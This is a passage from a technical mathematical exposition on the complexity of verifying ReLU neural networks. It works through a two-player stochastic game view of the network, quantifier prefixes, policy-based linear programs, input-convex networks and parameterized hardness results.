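The value of a state is the expected total payoff from that state onwards when both players play optimally. Since γ_i times the probability of moving to j is just |w_ij|, the values satisfy

V(i⁺) = max(0, b_i + Σ₊ w_ij V(j⁺) + Σ₋ |w_ij| V(j⁻))

V(i⁻) = min(0, −b_i + Σ₊ w_ij V(j⁻) + Σ₋ |w_ij| V(j⁺)),

where Σ₊ runs over the nodes j with a positive weight w_ij and Σ₋ over those with a negative one. The 0 in each equation is the payoff for stopping. Game theorists call these the Shapley–Bellman equations and solve them backwards from the end of the game. The end of this game is the input of the network, so solving the equations visits the layers in the same order as evaluating the network.

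The theorem of Gaubert and Vlassopoulos is that V(i⁺) = y_i and V(i⁻) = −y_i for every node i, where y_i is the value that the node returns. The proof is an induction over the layers. For the inputs, the claim holds by the definition of the terminal rewards. Now suppose it holds for every node j in the layer before node i. In the first equation, a positive weight contributes w_ij y_j. A negative weight contributes |w_ij| · (−y_j), which is again w_ij y_j. The expression for continuing is therefore the node's weighted sum plus bias, s, and

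V(i⁺) = max(0, s) = y_i.

In the second equation every term has the opposite sign, so V(i⁻) = min(0, −s) = −y_i.

### Playing the example

For the input (10, 10), the network returns 56. The game starts at y⁺. If Max continues, Max receives the bias 7, and the game moves to h₁⁺ with probability 2/7 or, because the weight of h₂ is −5, to h₂⁻ with probability 5/7.

At h₁⁺ it is still Max's turn. Continuing is worth 42 + 15 · (7/15 · 10 − 8/15 · 10) = 32, which is better than 0, so Max continues. At h₂⁻ it is Min's turn. Both incoming weights of h₂ are negative, so the game would move on to x₁⁺ or x₂⁺, and continuing is worth −33 + 3 · (1/3 · 10 + 2/3 · 10) = −3. Min prefers this to 0 and continues as well. The value at y⁺ is then

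7 + 7 · (2/7 · 32 + 5/7 · (−3)) = 7 + 64 − 15 = 56.

A policy is a player's fixed choice, stop or continue, at every state that the player controls. The next table gives the expected payoff for the other choices in the hidden layer, with Max continuing at y⁺. (Stopping at y⁺ gives 0.)

| | Min continues at h₂⁻ | Min stops at h₂⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Max continues at h₁⁺ | 56 | 71 |
| Max stops at h₁⁺ | −8 | 7 |

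Neither player gains by deviating alone from the top left cell. Min would raise the payoff to 71 by stopping, and Max would lower it to −8.

In this example both players continue at every state they reach. This contradicts a formula in the paper that makes Min's optimal choice at i⁻ always the opposite of Max's at i⁺. At h₂ the sum is 3, so Max would continue at h₂⁺, and by the formula Min should stop at h₂⁻, which gives 71 instead of 56. The formula is wrong, but the recursion equations are right. Max compares s with 0 and Min compares −s with 0, so both continue when s is positive and stop when s is negative. If s is 0, both options have the same value. The two optimal policies therefore agree at every node and match the activation pattern.

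The 56 is an average payoff, and no single run of the game produces it. If both players always continue, there are four routes from the output to the inputs. The route through h₁ to x₁ has probability 2/7 · 7/15 = 2/15 and a payoff of 7 + 7 · 42 + 7 · 15 · 10 = 1,351. The route through h₁ to x₂ has probability 16/105 and a payoff of −749. The two routes through h₂ have a total probability of 5/7 and a payoff of −14 each. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities gives 56.

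### What the two states per node achieve

Since −y_i is the value of a separate state, no coefficient in the recursion is negative, so raising the value of one state never lowers the value of another. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos use this to bound the output over a box of inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 10. For an upper bound, we give each terminal state the largest reward it can have in the box, which is 10 at x_j⁺ and 0 at x_j⁻. Then V(h₁⁺) = 42 + 70 = 112, V(h₂⁻) = −33 + 30 = −3, and the value at y⁺ is 7 + 224 − 15 = 216.

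The true maximum over this square is 116. The game overshoots because it uses x₂ = 0 to compute h₁ and x₂ = 10 to compute h₂. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos point out that this calculation is the same as abstract interpretation with boxes, an established program analysis method that is known to be coarse. It takes one pass through the network and can prove that all outputs are below 217, but not that they are below 120, which is also true.

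### From the value to a quantifier prefix

The absence of negative coefficients also makes it possible to turn the recursion into a formula with quantifiers. Record each choice as a bit, 1 for continue and 0 for stop. In the example, let a be Max's bit at y⁺, b Max's bit at h₁⁺ and c Min's bit at h₂⁻. The game never reaches h₁⁻ or h₂⁺ from y⁺, so these three bits suffice. The expected payoff is

E = a · (7 + 2b · (7x₁ − 8x₂ + 42) + 5c · (x₁ + 2x₂ − 33)),

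and the output is the value that E takes when Max chooses a and b to make it large and Min chooses c to make it small. "The output is at least α" therefore becomes

∃a ∃b ∀c : E ≥ α.

At (10, 10), this is true for α = 50, because setting a = b = 1 gives a payoff of 56 or 71, depending on c. It is false for α = 60, because c = 1 reduces that payoff to 56, and setting a or b to 0 makes the payoff at most 7.

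The same works for any depth d. Number the layers from the output, so that layer 1 is the output layer and layer d the first hidden layer. Once we have fixed the bits in layers 1 to k, the expected payoff is a constant plus a sum of the values of the states in layer k + 1, each with a coefficient of at least 0. Each of these values is a maximum or minimum over one bit. A maximum or minimum can be moved in front of such a sum without changing the result, since a larger term always makes the sum at least as large. (With a negative coefficient, the maximum would have to become a minimum.) Repeating this step for each layer down to the inputs shows that the output is at least α exactly when

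∃p₁ ∀q₁ ∃p₂ ∀q₂ … ∃p_d ∀q_d : E(x, p, q) ≥ α.

Here p_k lists Max's bits in layer k, and q_k lists Min's. The condition is that there is a p_1 such that, for every q_1, there is a p_2 such that, for every q_2, and so on, the expected payoff is at least α. For "the output is at most α", each ∃ becomes ∀, each ∀ becomes ∃, and the final inequality becomes E ≤ α.

These are the layer quantifiers, and they range over one bit per state, so at most two bits per node. One bit per state is enough even if many routes lead to it, because the best choice at a state does not depend on how the game got there. The bits describe steps in the network's computation, whereas an input quantifier ranges over something the network receives, such as the pixels of an image.

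### What the chance moves add

Two players also choose truth values in turn in the usual game for a quantified Boolean formula, which has no chance moves. Some ReLU networks give a game of this simple kind. Consider a chain with one node per layer:

u = max(x, 0), v = max(2 − u, 0), y = max(3 − v, 0).

Each node has a single incoming weight, so every move has probability 1. The condition "y ≥ 2" can be rewritten down the chain one node at a time, with each step giving a bound on one number. It holds exactly when v ≤ 1, which holds exactly when u ≥ 1, which holds exactly when x ≥ 1.

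This pattern fails at a node with several incoming weights. The condition 2h₁ − 5h₂ + 7 ≥ 50 cannot be split into separate bounds on h₁ and h₂, since the pairs (32, 3) and (24, 1) satisfy it but (24, 3) does not. In the game, a move at such a node leads at random to one of several states, and the inequality concerns the average over all of them. The players' bits therefore cannot determine whether it holds by following a single route, and the formula after the prefix has to compare a weighted sum with α.

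The final check still takes polynomial time. A network with d layers of k nodes each can have k^d routes from the output to the inputs, but the check does not need to list them. With all bits fixed, the recursion computes E in one pass, using the chosen option at each state instead of a maximum or minimum. One could translate this arithmetic into a formula with "and", "or" and "not" by adding auxiliary variables to the last block, because every polynomial-time check can be translated this way.

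### Negative weights and the number of blocks

With d layers, the prefix above has 2d blocks on paper, but some of them are empty and others can merge. The game starts at a state of Max, so Min has no choice to make in layer 1. Within a layer, the order of the two players' choices does not matter, because each bit affects only the term of its own state. We can therefore let Max choose first in layer 2, Min first in layer 3, Max first in layer 4, and so on:

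layer 1: ∃ layer 2: ∃∀ layer 3: ∀∃ layer 4: ∃∀ …

Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind now form a single block. A network of depth d needs at most d blocks, and the example of depth two has the prefix ∃∀. (Reordering can go much further, since each player has an optimal policy that does not depend on what the other does.)

The number of remaining blocks depends on the negative weights. If all weights are positive, Min never moves, and Gaubert and Vlassopoulos note that the game reduces to a Markov decision process, a one-player game with chance. The prefix is then a single ∃ block, whatever the depth. In general, the player can change between layer k and layer k + 1 only if there is a negative weight between them. If there is none, Max's states in layer k lead only to Max's states in layer k + 1, and Min's lead only to Min's, so each player's choices in the two layers can share a block.

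Negative weights on the inputs add no quantifier blocks, because no player makes a choice after reaching an input. In the example, the weights −8, −1 and −2 only determine the sign of the terminal reward, and the −5 alone creates the second block. If t is the number of layers after the first hidden layer that have at least one negative incoming weight, then t + 1 blocks suffice. The chain with u, v and y has t = 2 and the prefix ∃∀∃. Trained networks normally have negative weights in every layer, so in practice t + 1 equals the depth.

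### The bound that the prefix gives

For a given rational input, the players choose polynomially many bits in the d blocks of the prefix, and the check at the end takes polynomial time. By the definition of the polynomial hierarchy, the condition "the output is at least α" is therefore in Σ_d^P.

A verification question also quantifies over the input. By the linear-programming argument of Sälzer and Lange, if some permitted input gives an output of at least α, so does one of polynomial length. We can therefore put the input in the first ∃ block, and the number of blocks stays d. If the question is whether all permitted inputs give an output of at least α, the ∀ over the input adds a block. If a counterexample exists, there is again one of polynomial length.

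| Depth | Prefix for "output ≥ α" at a given input | Some permitted input gives output ≥ α | All permitted inputs give output ≥ α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∃ | Σ_1^P | Π_2^P |
| 2 | ∃∀ | Σ_2^P | Π_3^P |
| 3 | ∃∀∃ | Σ_3^P | Π_4^P |
| 20 | 20 blocks | Σ_20^P | Π_21^P |
| not fixed | one block per layer | PSPACE | PSPACE |

The last row applies when the depth is part of the instance. No fixed level then covers all networks, but we can still use the polynomial-memory algorithm for quantified Boolean formulas by running it for each input of polynomial length in turn.

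These upper bounds are naive, since evaluating the network at a given input takes only polynomial time. The last column depends on the direction of the inequality. For "All permitted inputs give an output of at most α", the first layer also begins with ∀, so the question is in Π_d^P, one level below the corresponding question with "at least".

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos do not claim this bound or place any verification question in a complexity class. When they discuss verification, they treat policies as certificates that an input passes or fails a threshold.

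### The same function as a difference of two maxima

An older description of ReLU networks needs only two quantifier blocks at any depth. It comes from tropical algebra, which replaces addition with maximum and multiplication with addition. A tropical polynomial is a maximum of finitely many affine functions (linear functions plus a constant). Division becomes subtraction, so a tropical rational function is a difference of two such maxima. Liwen Zhang, Gregory Naitzat and Lek-Heng Lim showed in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that ReLU networks compute exactly these functions.

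For the example network, the difference is

y = max(14x₁ − 16x₂ + 91, −5x₁ − 10x₂ + 165, 7) − max(−5x₁ − 10x₂ + 165, 0).

At (10, 10) the first maximum is 71 and the second is 15, which gives 56 again. *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2025) explains that checking whether such a function is at least 0 means comparing the two maxima. For a threshold α, the function is at least α exactly when some term of the first maximum is at least α plus every term of the second. This is an ∃∀ statement, and if both lists of terms are written out, an algorithm can check all the pairs.

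As with two-level lattice networks, the trouble is the length of the lists. The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth, though only polynomially with width, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). Consider a layer with two nodes that computes

T(x) = max(2x, 0) − max(4x − 2, 0),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. (The next layer does the subtraction.) Applying T twice gives two such peaks between 0 and 1, and applying it 20 times gives 2¹⁹ peaks, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 linear pieces. In one variable, a maximum of n affine functions changes slope at most n − 1 times, so a difference of maxima with n and m terms has at most n + m − 1 pieces. Writing this function as a difference of two maxima therefore takes more than a million terms. The network has 20 hidden layers of two nodes and one output node, 41 nodes in all,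 so the game has 82 states apart from the input's, and its prefix has at most 21 blocks.

Translating a network into a difference of two maxima is thus not a polynomial-time reduction in general, so the two quantifier blocks do not show that the original question is in Σ_2^P. Using one variable per node, as in the linear programs for activation patterns, avoids both the long lists and the alternations. Wurm uses this approach to describe the whole network with a quantifier-free formula whose length is linear in the network's size.

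The number of blocks in the game's prefix can also differ between networks that compute the same function. *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (2024) states that every tropical rational function of k inputs has a ReLU network of depth at most ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. For one input the bound is two, so the function with 2²⁰ pieces also has a network whose prefix is ∃∀. That network needs about a million hidden nodes, because with one input and one hidden layer each node can add only one change of slope.

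## Why the layer quantifiers do not raise the complexity

The layer quantifiers give an upper bound of Σ_20^P for reachability in a network of depth 20, but a proof using activation patterns gives the tighter bound of NP. Analyzing the game that produces these quantifiers also gives the NP bound, and it shows how they differ from the quantifiers of a general Boolean formula.

### The prefix at a given input

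For a given input x, the statement

∃p₁ ∀q₁ ∃p₂ ∀q₂ … ∃p_d ∀q_d : E(x, p, q) ≥ α

is true exactly when the output at x is at least α. Evaluating the network solves the game backwards, so an algorithm can decide the whole prefix with one evaluation and a comparison with α. For a given input, the question is therefore in P at any depth.

One can also solve a quantified Boolean formula backwards as a game, but this takes far longer. The right choice for a variable can depend on all the earlier choices, so a formula with n variables can have 2ⁿ⁻¹ different positions before the last move. In the network's game, earlier moves only add a constant to the payoff and multiply the rest by a positive factor. Neither changes which option is better, so the best move depends only on the current state. A network with 20 layers of 100 nodes has 4,000 states apart from the inputs, and the backward computation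 finds one number for each.

By the bound of Sälzer and Lange, an algorithm can guess an input of polynomial length and evaluate the network on it, which already removes the layer quantifiers from reachability. Such a certificate covers only one input, whereas policies give certificates that cover whole regions and show what happens to the quantifiers when the input is still unknown.

### Every order gives the same answer

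In most games of this kind, choosing first is a disadvantage. For example, a player who wants the earlier formula "u and v differ" to be true can guarantee this only by choosing second.

In the network's game, going first costs nothing. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos take this from a standard theorem about stochastic games that goes back to Lloyd Shapley. At any given input, Max has a policy π* and Min has a policy σ* such that

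E(π, σ*) ≤ V ≤ E(π*, σ)

for all policies π and σ, where V is the value of the game. Such a pair is a saddle point. With π*, Max is sure of at least V even if Min knows the policy in advance, and with σ*, Min can hold the payoff to V in the same way. Hence

max_π min_σ E = min_σ max_π E = V.

In the example network at the input (10, 10), the payoffs are 56 and 71 if Max continues at h₁⁺, and −8 and 7 if Max stops there. If Max chooses first, continuing guarantees 56 and stopping guarantees −8, so Max continues. If Min chooses first, Max can then get either 56 or 71, depending on Min's choice, so Min makes the choice that limits Max to 56.

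The statements "∃π ∀σ : E ≥ α" and "∀σ ∃π : E ≥ α" are therefore equivalent. The theorem covers only these two orders, in which one player chooses everything before the other begins. The layer-by-layer prefix lies between them, and a short argument that is not in the paper extends the equivalence to it. Moving one of Max's bits to the right, past some of Min's, lets Max see more of Min's choices before choosing that bit, so a true statement stays true. Such moves can turn ∃π ∀σ into any given order, and then turn that order into ∀σ ∃π. The ∃π ∀σ statement therefore implies the statement with the given order, which implies the ∀σ ∃π statement. Since the first and last are equivalent, all orders of the layer quantifiers give the same answer.

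Two blocks are therefore enough at any depth, and with the input in the first ∃ block, reachability is in Σ_2^P.

The quantifier over the input does not take part in this reordering, because the optimal policies depend on the input. Consider the network

u = max(x, 0), v = max(x − ½, 0), y = max(u − 2v, 0)

with x between 0 and 1. Its output rises from 0 to ½ at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so no input gives ¾. Min has one choice, at v⁻. If Max always continues, the payoff is x when Min stops and x − 2(x − ½) = 1 − x when Min continues. For each of Min's two policies, some input gives a payoff of 1, namely x = 1 for the first and x = 0 for the second. Thus

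∀σ ∃x ∃π : E ≥ ¾ is true, and

∃x ∀σ ∃π : E ≥ ¾ is false.

### The inputs that one policy certifies

Let f(x) be the output at x, and let f^π(x) be the payoff when Max uses the policy π and Min replies as well as possible. For every policy, f^π(x) is at most f(x). It can be smaller because π may be a poor choice for that input, but for every x some policy reaches f(x). We say that π certifies x for the threshold α if f^π(x) ≥ α.

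If both players' policies are fixed, the payoff is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If only Max's policy π is fixed, Min picks the smallest of finitely many such functions, so the inputs that π certifies as having an output of at least α form a polyhedron, a set described by finitely many linear inequalities. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos prove this, and that the union of these polyhedra over all of Max's policies is exactly the set of inputs with an output of at least α. Similarly, Min's policies give a union of polyhedra for the inputs with an output of at most some β. They compare Max to a prosecutor who tries to prove that an input has a property, and Min to the defence, which tries to prove the opposite.

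In the example network, let π continue at y⁺ and h₁⁺. Then

f^π(x) = min(14x₁ − 16x₂ + 91, 19x₁ − 6x₂ − 74),

where the first expression is the payoff if Min stops at h₂⁻ and the second is the payoff if Min continues. For α = 50, the polyhedron consists of all inputs with 14x₁ − 16x₂ ≥ −41 and 19x₁ − 6x₂ ≥ 124.

Writing down such a list of inequalities is not practical in general, because there can be one for every policy of Min. Take n inputs and the output

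y = max(2 − |x₁| − … − |x_n|, 0),

with two hidden nodes for each absolute value. The output is at least 1 where |x₁| + … + |x_n| ≤ 1. With three inputs this set is an octahedron, which has eight faces, and with n inputs it has 2ⁿ. For n = 20, the network has 41 nodes and the polyhedron needs 1,048,576 inequalities.

### A linear program for a policy

We can avoid the long list by adding a variable v(s) for each state s. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos do not discuss how to describe the polyhedra compactly, but their recursion supplies the constraints. For a fixed policy π they are

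v(i⁺) = b_i + Σ₊ w_ij v(j⁺) + Σ₋ |w_ij| v(j⁻), if π continues at i⁺;

v(i⁺) = 0, if π stops at i⁺;

v(i⁻) ≤ 0 and v(i⁻) ≤ −b_i + Σ₊ w_ij v(j⁻) + Σ₋ |w_ij| v(j⁺), for every state of Min;

v(x_j⁺) = x_j and v(x_j⁻) = −x_j, for every input;

v(y⁺) ≥ α, and the inequalities that define the permitted inputs A.

As before, Σ₊ runs over the positive weights of node i and Σ₋ over the negative ones. Each node adds three constraints, and each weight occurs at most twice, so the program's length is linear in the network's length. The network with 20 inputs and 41 nodes needs 123 constraints for its nodes.

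The program is exact, meaning that for a given x in A, it has a solution if and only if π certifies x. This holds even though the constraints for Min's states only require v(i⁻) to be no larger than either of two numbers, while the true value at i⁻ is the smaller of the two.

To see this, let V^π(s) be the value of state s when Max uses π and Min replies optimally. If π certifies x, these values satisfy all the constraints. For the converse, take any solution. At the inputs, v(s) equals V^π(s). Suppose v(s) ≤ V^π(s) holds for all states in one layer. In the constraints for the next layer of the network, every coefficient is w_ij with w_ij positive, or |w_ij|. Replacing each v by the corresponding V^π can therefore only raise the right-hand sides, and v(s) ≤ V^π(s) holds in that layer too. At the output this gives

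α ≤ v(y⁺) ≤ V^π(y⁺) = f^π(x),

so π certifies x.

The proof requires two states per node. If a constraint contained a term such as −5v(h), where v(h) has only upper bounds, a solution could make v(h) very negative and raise the output variable above any threshold. The game avoids this by including the minus sign in the state h⁻, so the coefficient is 5.

For the example network with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 10 and α = 100, the policy that continues at y⁺ and h₁⁺ gives the program

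v(h₁⁺) = 42 + 7x₁ − 8x₂,

v(h₂⁻) ≤ 0 and v(h₂⁻) ≤ −33 + x₁ + 2x₂,

v(y⁺) = 7 + 2v(h₁⁺) + 5v(h₂⁻) ≥ 100,

leaving out the states that play cannot reach. At (10, 0), the values 112, −23 and 116 solve it.

### Membership in NP and coNP

Some permitted input gives an output of at least α exactly when some policy of Max certifies some permitted input. An algorithm can therefore guess a policy π, using one bit per state of Max, and solve the resulting linear program, so the question is in NP at any depth. The ∀ over Min's bits disappears because, once π is fixed, finding Min's best reply is part of the linear program. The ∃ over Max's bits remains because the union of the polyhedra for different policies need not be convex, so linear programming cannot search all of it at once.

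The same program handles output conditions with several outputs and several inequalities. A condition Σ c_k y_k ≥ γ becomes

Σ₊ c_k v(y_k⁺) + Σ₋ |c_k| v(y_k⁻) ≥ γ,

where the sums now run over the positive and negative c_k. The coefficients are again nonnegative, so the proof carries over, and strict inequalities need only the extra variable from the earlier linear program.

A policy of Max that certifies a permitted input is enough to prove that the answer to the safety question "do all permitted inputs give an output below α?" is no. For the question "do all permitted inputs give an output of at least α?", a policy of Min proves a "no" answer in the same way, with the inequalities reversed. So both questions are in coNP, although the game's quantifier prefix alone only places the second in Π_21^P at depth 20.

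These arguments apply only if every node of the network is written out. If a short description represents a block that runs exponentially many times, a policy has exponentially many bits and is too long to guess.

### Policies compared with activation patterns

An activation pattern fixes every node as on or off, and its linear program covers only the inputs with that pattern. A policy of Max fixes Max's choices but leaves Min's open, so it can cover inputs with many patterns. In the example, the second hidden node is on at (10, 10), where the output is 56, and off at (40, 0), where the output is 651. The policy that continues at y⁺ and h₁⁺ certifies both inputs for α = 50.

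A policy can certify inputs at which it is not optimal. At (11, 15), the hidden sums are −1 and −8, so both hidden nodes are off and the output is 7. Continuing at h₁⁺ lowers Max's payoff from 7 to 5, which is still enough for any α up to 5.

Conversely, given any pattern, let π be the policy that continues at i⁺ exactly when the pattern has node i on. This policy is optimal at every input with that pattern, so it certifies all such inputs whose output is at least α.

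Policies can also be shorter, because they only need to cover states that play can reach. In a network with one hidden layer, Max moves at the output and at the hidden nodes with a positive output weight. Suppose α is positive and 10 out of 100 hidden nodes have a positive output weight. Max must continue at the output, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies to try, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns for the hidden layer. The reduction depends on the direction of the inequality. For outputs of at most β, the certificates are Min's policies, and Min moves at the other 90 hidden nodes.

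### Player changes do not measure difficulty

If all weights after the first hidden layer are nonnegative, Max makes every choice from y⁺ until play reaches an input. The weights on the inputs may have any sign. The output is then a maximum of affine functions, one for each policy, so it is convex. Such networks are called input-convex.

A single linear program can find a permitted input with an output of at most β. Its constraints are v(i) ≥ 0 and v(i) ≥ b_i + Σ w_ij v(j) for every node, and v(y) ≤ β at the output. The same induction as before, with the inequalities reversed, shows that the true output is at most v(y). Deciding whether such an input exists is therefore in P at any depth.

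Finding an input with an output of at least α is NP-hard for these networks, even with one hidden layer. Take the network that Froese, Grillo and Skutella build from a graph, with one input per vertex, but let every edge have weight 1 and every input lie between 0 and 1. It then computes

f(x) = Σ |x_i − x_j|

over all edges, and all its output weights are 1. If we hold every input but one fixed, f is convex in the remaining input, so it is largest at 0 or 1. We can therefore move the inputs to 0 or 1 one after another without lowering the output. At an input of zeros and ones, f counts the edges between the vertices with value 1 and those with value 0. Some permitted input thus gives an output of at least k exactly when some division of the vertices into two groups has at least k edges between the groups. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-complete.

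| Question about an input-convex network | Prefix with layer quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does some permitted input give an output ≥ α? | ∃x ∃p | NP-complete |
| Do all permitted inputs give an output ≤ β? | ∀x ∀p | coNP-complete |
| Does some permitted input give an output ≤ β? | ∃x ∀p | in P |
| Do all permitted inputs give an output ≥ α? | ∀x ∃p | in P |

The two questions with an alternation are the easy ones because they amount to minimising a convex function, which linear programming can do here. The other two amount to maximising that function.

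Networks with one node per layer and only negative weights are at the other extreme. The player changes after every move, so the prefix has as many blocks as the network has layers, yet Bournez and colleagues show that verification takes polynomial time at width 1. If the nodes return their sums without taking a maximum, neither player has a choice. Wurm notes that such a network computes a linear function plus a constant, and the usual verification questions become linear programs.

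*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests input-convex networks, among other architectures, for avoiding the general hardness of verification. Whether they help depends on the property being verified. If the output is a danger score and safety means that the score never exceeds β, verification is coNP-complete for these networks too.

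The gain is clearer for the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. Froese and colleagues show how to compute it in polynomial time for input-convex networks when the size of an input change is the sum of the absolute changes in the d inputs. The constant is then the largest absolute slope in any single input, and they find it by solving 2d linear programs, one for each input and sign. If the size of a change is instead the largest absolute change in any one input, their method needs 2^d programs. Both methods use Hertrich and Loho's compact description of all the slopes such a network can have. Like the program for a policy, this description uses auxiliary variables to avoid an exponentially long list.

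### Depth and the number of inputs

Depth does matter when the number of inputs is small. NP-completeness does not show this, because it concerns running time only as a function of the total instance size N. Parameterised complexity measures running time in terms of both N and a second number k, called the parameter. A question is fixed-parameter tractable, or in FPT, if an algorithm decides it in time f(k) · N^c, where f is any function and c does not depend on k. It is in the larger class XP if the exponent may grow with k. For N = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^k · N steps needs about a million, and one that takes N^k steps needs 10³⁰.

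Between FPT and XP lies the W-hierarchy:

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP.

A standard W[1]-complete problem is to decide whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another, with k as the parameter. For t ≥ 2, a W[t]-complete problem is to decide whether a formula with t alternating levels of "and" and "or", with "and" outermost, has a satisfying assignment that sets exactly k variables to true. Reductions must run in FPT time and keep the new parameter below some function of the old one. Most experts believe that W[1]-hard problems are not in FPT.

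The W hierarchy and the polynomial hierarchy both count alternations, but of different things. In the W hierarchy, each level of the formula acts like a quantifier over the formula's parts, because an "and" holds if all of its parts hold and an "or" holds if at least one does. A polynomial-time algorithm can check all the parts, so only the assignment has to be guessed. The problem for W[t] is therefore in NP for every t, and adding levels to the formula does not move it higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

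Froese and colleagues take the number d of inputs as the parameter and ask whether a network with ℓ layers, whose output node does not apply the maximum, gives a positive output for at least one input. With n nodes per layer, each hidden layer can divide every existing region into roughly n^d parts, so enumerating the linear pieces takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. With n = 100 and d = 2, the formula gives 10⁴ for two layers and 10⁴⁰ for eleven.

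They also show that one can hardly do better. For two layers, they start from a graph whose vertices have k colours and ask whether it contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. The network has one input per colour, and setting an input to a vertex's label selects that vertex. They choose whole numbers as labels so that adding the labels at the two ends of an edge gives a different sum for every edge. For example, the labels 1 and 2 for one colour and 4 and 8 for another give the sums 5, 6, 9 and 10. For each colour, a function with values between 0 and 1 has a narrow peak at every label of that colour. For each pair of colours, a similar function of the sum of the two inputs peaks at the sums that belong to edges. With three colours there are six such functions, and their total reaches 6 if the required vertices exist and is at most 5 at every input if they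 don't.

The network needs only k inputs, whereas the usual reductions use one for every variable or vertex. This makes the question W[1]-hard, and the 2024 paper by Froese, Grillo and Skutella had left open whether it is in FPT. The running-time bound assumes the exponential time hypothesis, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than n. Under this assumption, no algorithm for two layers runs in time ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) for any function ρ.

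A September 2026 revision adds the result that, for every fixed number of layers ℓ, the question is W[ℓ−1]-hard. In the reduction, the k inputs encode the k true variables of a formula with ℓ − 1 levels. The first hidden layer decodes the inputs, each further hidden layer computes one level of "and"s or "or"s, and the output node computes the last "and". More layers thus allow a more complicated check of the same k choices.

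For some properties, adding one layer makes an easy problem hard. The table lists results from the revision, with the number of inputs as the parameter.

| Question about the network | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output positive anywhere? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Is the output different from 0 anywhere? | polynomial time | W[1]-hard |
| Is the function convex? | polynomial time | W[1]-hard |
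| Do two different inputs give the same outputs? | in FPT | W[1]-hard |

If the depth may grow, the problem is hard even with a single input. The fractal construction of Bournez and colleagues shows this for networks of width 4, and Froese and colleagues give a proof with wider networks and far fewer layers. Froese and colleagues encode the k true variables as the digits of one number, in a base equal to the number of variables. With ten variables numbered from 0 to 9, the input 472 represents variables 4, 7 and 2. The network extracts one digit per hidden layer and passes all the digits to a subnetwork that evaluates the formula. For a formula with t levels, k + t + 1 layers suffice.

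Layers can therefore replace inputs. With d inputs, each needs to encode only about k/d digits, so a hundred choices can be encoded with one input and about a hundred layers, or with ten inputs and about ten layers, plus the layers for the formula. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)². The enumeration's exponent, (ℓ − 1)d, is always below (ℓ + d)², so it is optimal in terms of ℓ + d up to a constant factor.

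Froese and colleagues ask whether the question for ℓ layers is complete for W[ℓ−1], which would make the match between the two hierarchies exact. Their revision still lists this as open. Hardness is proved, but even for two layers they can show membership only in W[P], which contains every W[t]. If the match is exact and the levels of the W-hierarchy differ, no FPT-time algorithm can turn every network with ℓ layers into an equivalent one with ℓ − 1 layers and the same inputs.

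## Alternating quantifiers over inputs: how each level of the hierarchy is reached

In a reachability or safety question, a single quantifier covers the whole input. Many security questions split the input between two parties. Someone who attacks an image classifier may control a small patch of the image, while the rest is whatever the camera happens to see. With u for the patch and v for the rest, the attacker's question is whether

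∃u ∀v : N(u, v) ≥ t,

where N(u, v) is the network's score for the class the attacker wants and t is a threshold. *Query languages for neural networks* (2024) treats questions of this kind as queries in first-order logic over the real numbers, with a function symbol for the network. Queries with only universal quantifiers and linear arithmetic already cover many verification properties, and the full language adds alternating quantifiers and products of variables. Without the products, counting the blocks gives an upper bound in the polynomial hierarchy. For quantifiers over inputs, unlike those over layers, this bound is tight in the worst case.

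### An upper bound from the number of blocks

Suppose the inputs fall into k blocks x₁, …, x_k, each limited by its own linear inequalities, and the question is whether

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … : N(x₁, …, x_k) ≥ t.

Wurm translates such a question into a sentence about real addition. He takes the linear constraints that describe a node when it is on or off, joins the two cases with "or", and then joins the nodes with "and". The result is a formula G without quantifiers, whose length is linear in the size of the network. The node values h are new variables, so they need a quantifier. Once the inputs are fixed, exactly one list of node values satisfies G, and therefore the two statements

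∃h (G and y ≥ t) and ∀h (if G then y ≥ t)

are equivalent, where y is the value of the output node. We can use whichever of them matches the last block of inputs. For the patch question this gives

∃u ∀v ∀h (if G(u, v, h) then y ≥ t),

which still has two blocks. Wurm puts the node values into the block whose inputs determine them. Here they depend on u and v together, so they must go into the last block. The same method works if the condition compares several copies of the network on different inputs, such as an image and a perturbed version of it.

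The number of quantifier blocks has not changed, so Sontag's theorem (*Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy*, 1985) puts the question in Σ_k^P and the version that starts with ∀ in Π_k^P.

Real-valued choices cause no trouble because it is enough to consider numbers of polynomial length. In the patch question, eliminating v and h turns the set of all u that work against every v into a union of regions, each defined by linear inequalities in u. There may be exponentially many inequalities, but each has polynomial length because its coefficients come from determinants of the original coefficients. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *Decision Problems in Multilevel Linear Programming*, quote a lemma that any nonempty region defined by weak and strict rational inequalities contains a rational point whose length is polynomial in the number of variables and the length of the longest inequality.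 This bound does not depend on the number of inequalities, so if any patch works, one of polynomial length works.

With more blocks, we eliminate them one at a time, starting with the innermost. Each elimination can lengthen the inequalities by a polynomial factor, so the total growth stays polynomial as long as k is fixed. The final check evaluates the network at rational inputs of polynomial length, so the question meets the definition of Σ_k^P.

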